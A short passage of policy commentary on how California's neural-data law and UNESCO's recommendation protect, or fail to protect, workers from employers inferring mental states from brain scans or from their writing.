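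Some laws protect only data from the nervous system itself. California treats such data as sensitive, but its definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from other sources. Horiuchi imagines two employers who each receive a score indicating that an applicant is emotionally unstable, one from a headband that measures brain activity and the other from the applicant's writing. The applicant could lose the job either way, but California's rules on neural data could cover only the headband score.

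UNESCO's broader approach avoids this gap, but the recommendation does not specify which systems its principles cover or how to enforce them. Its reliance on workers' consent also has the same problem as the right to silence. If nearly all of a company's staff agree to a test meant to identify leakers, the few who refuse may become the suspects.
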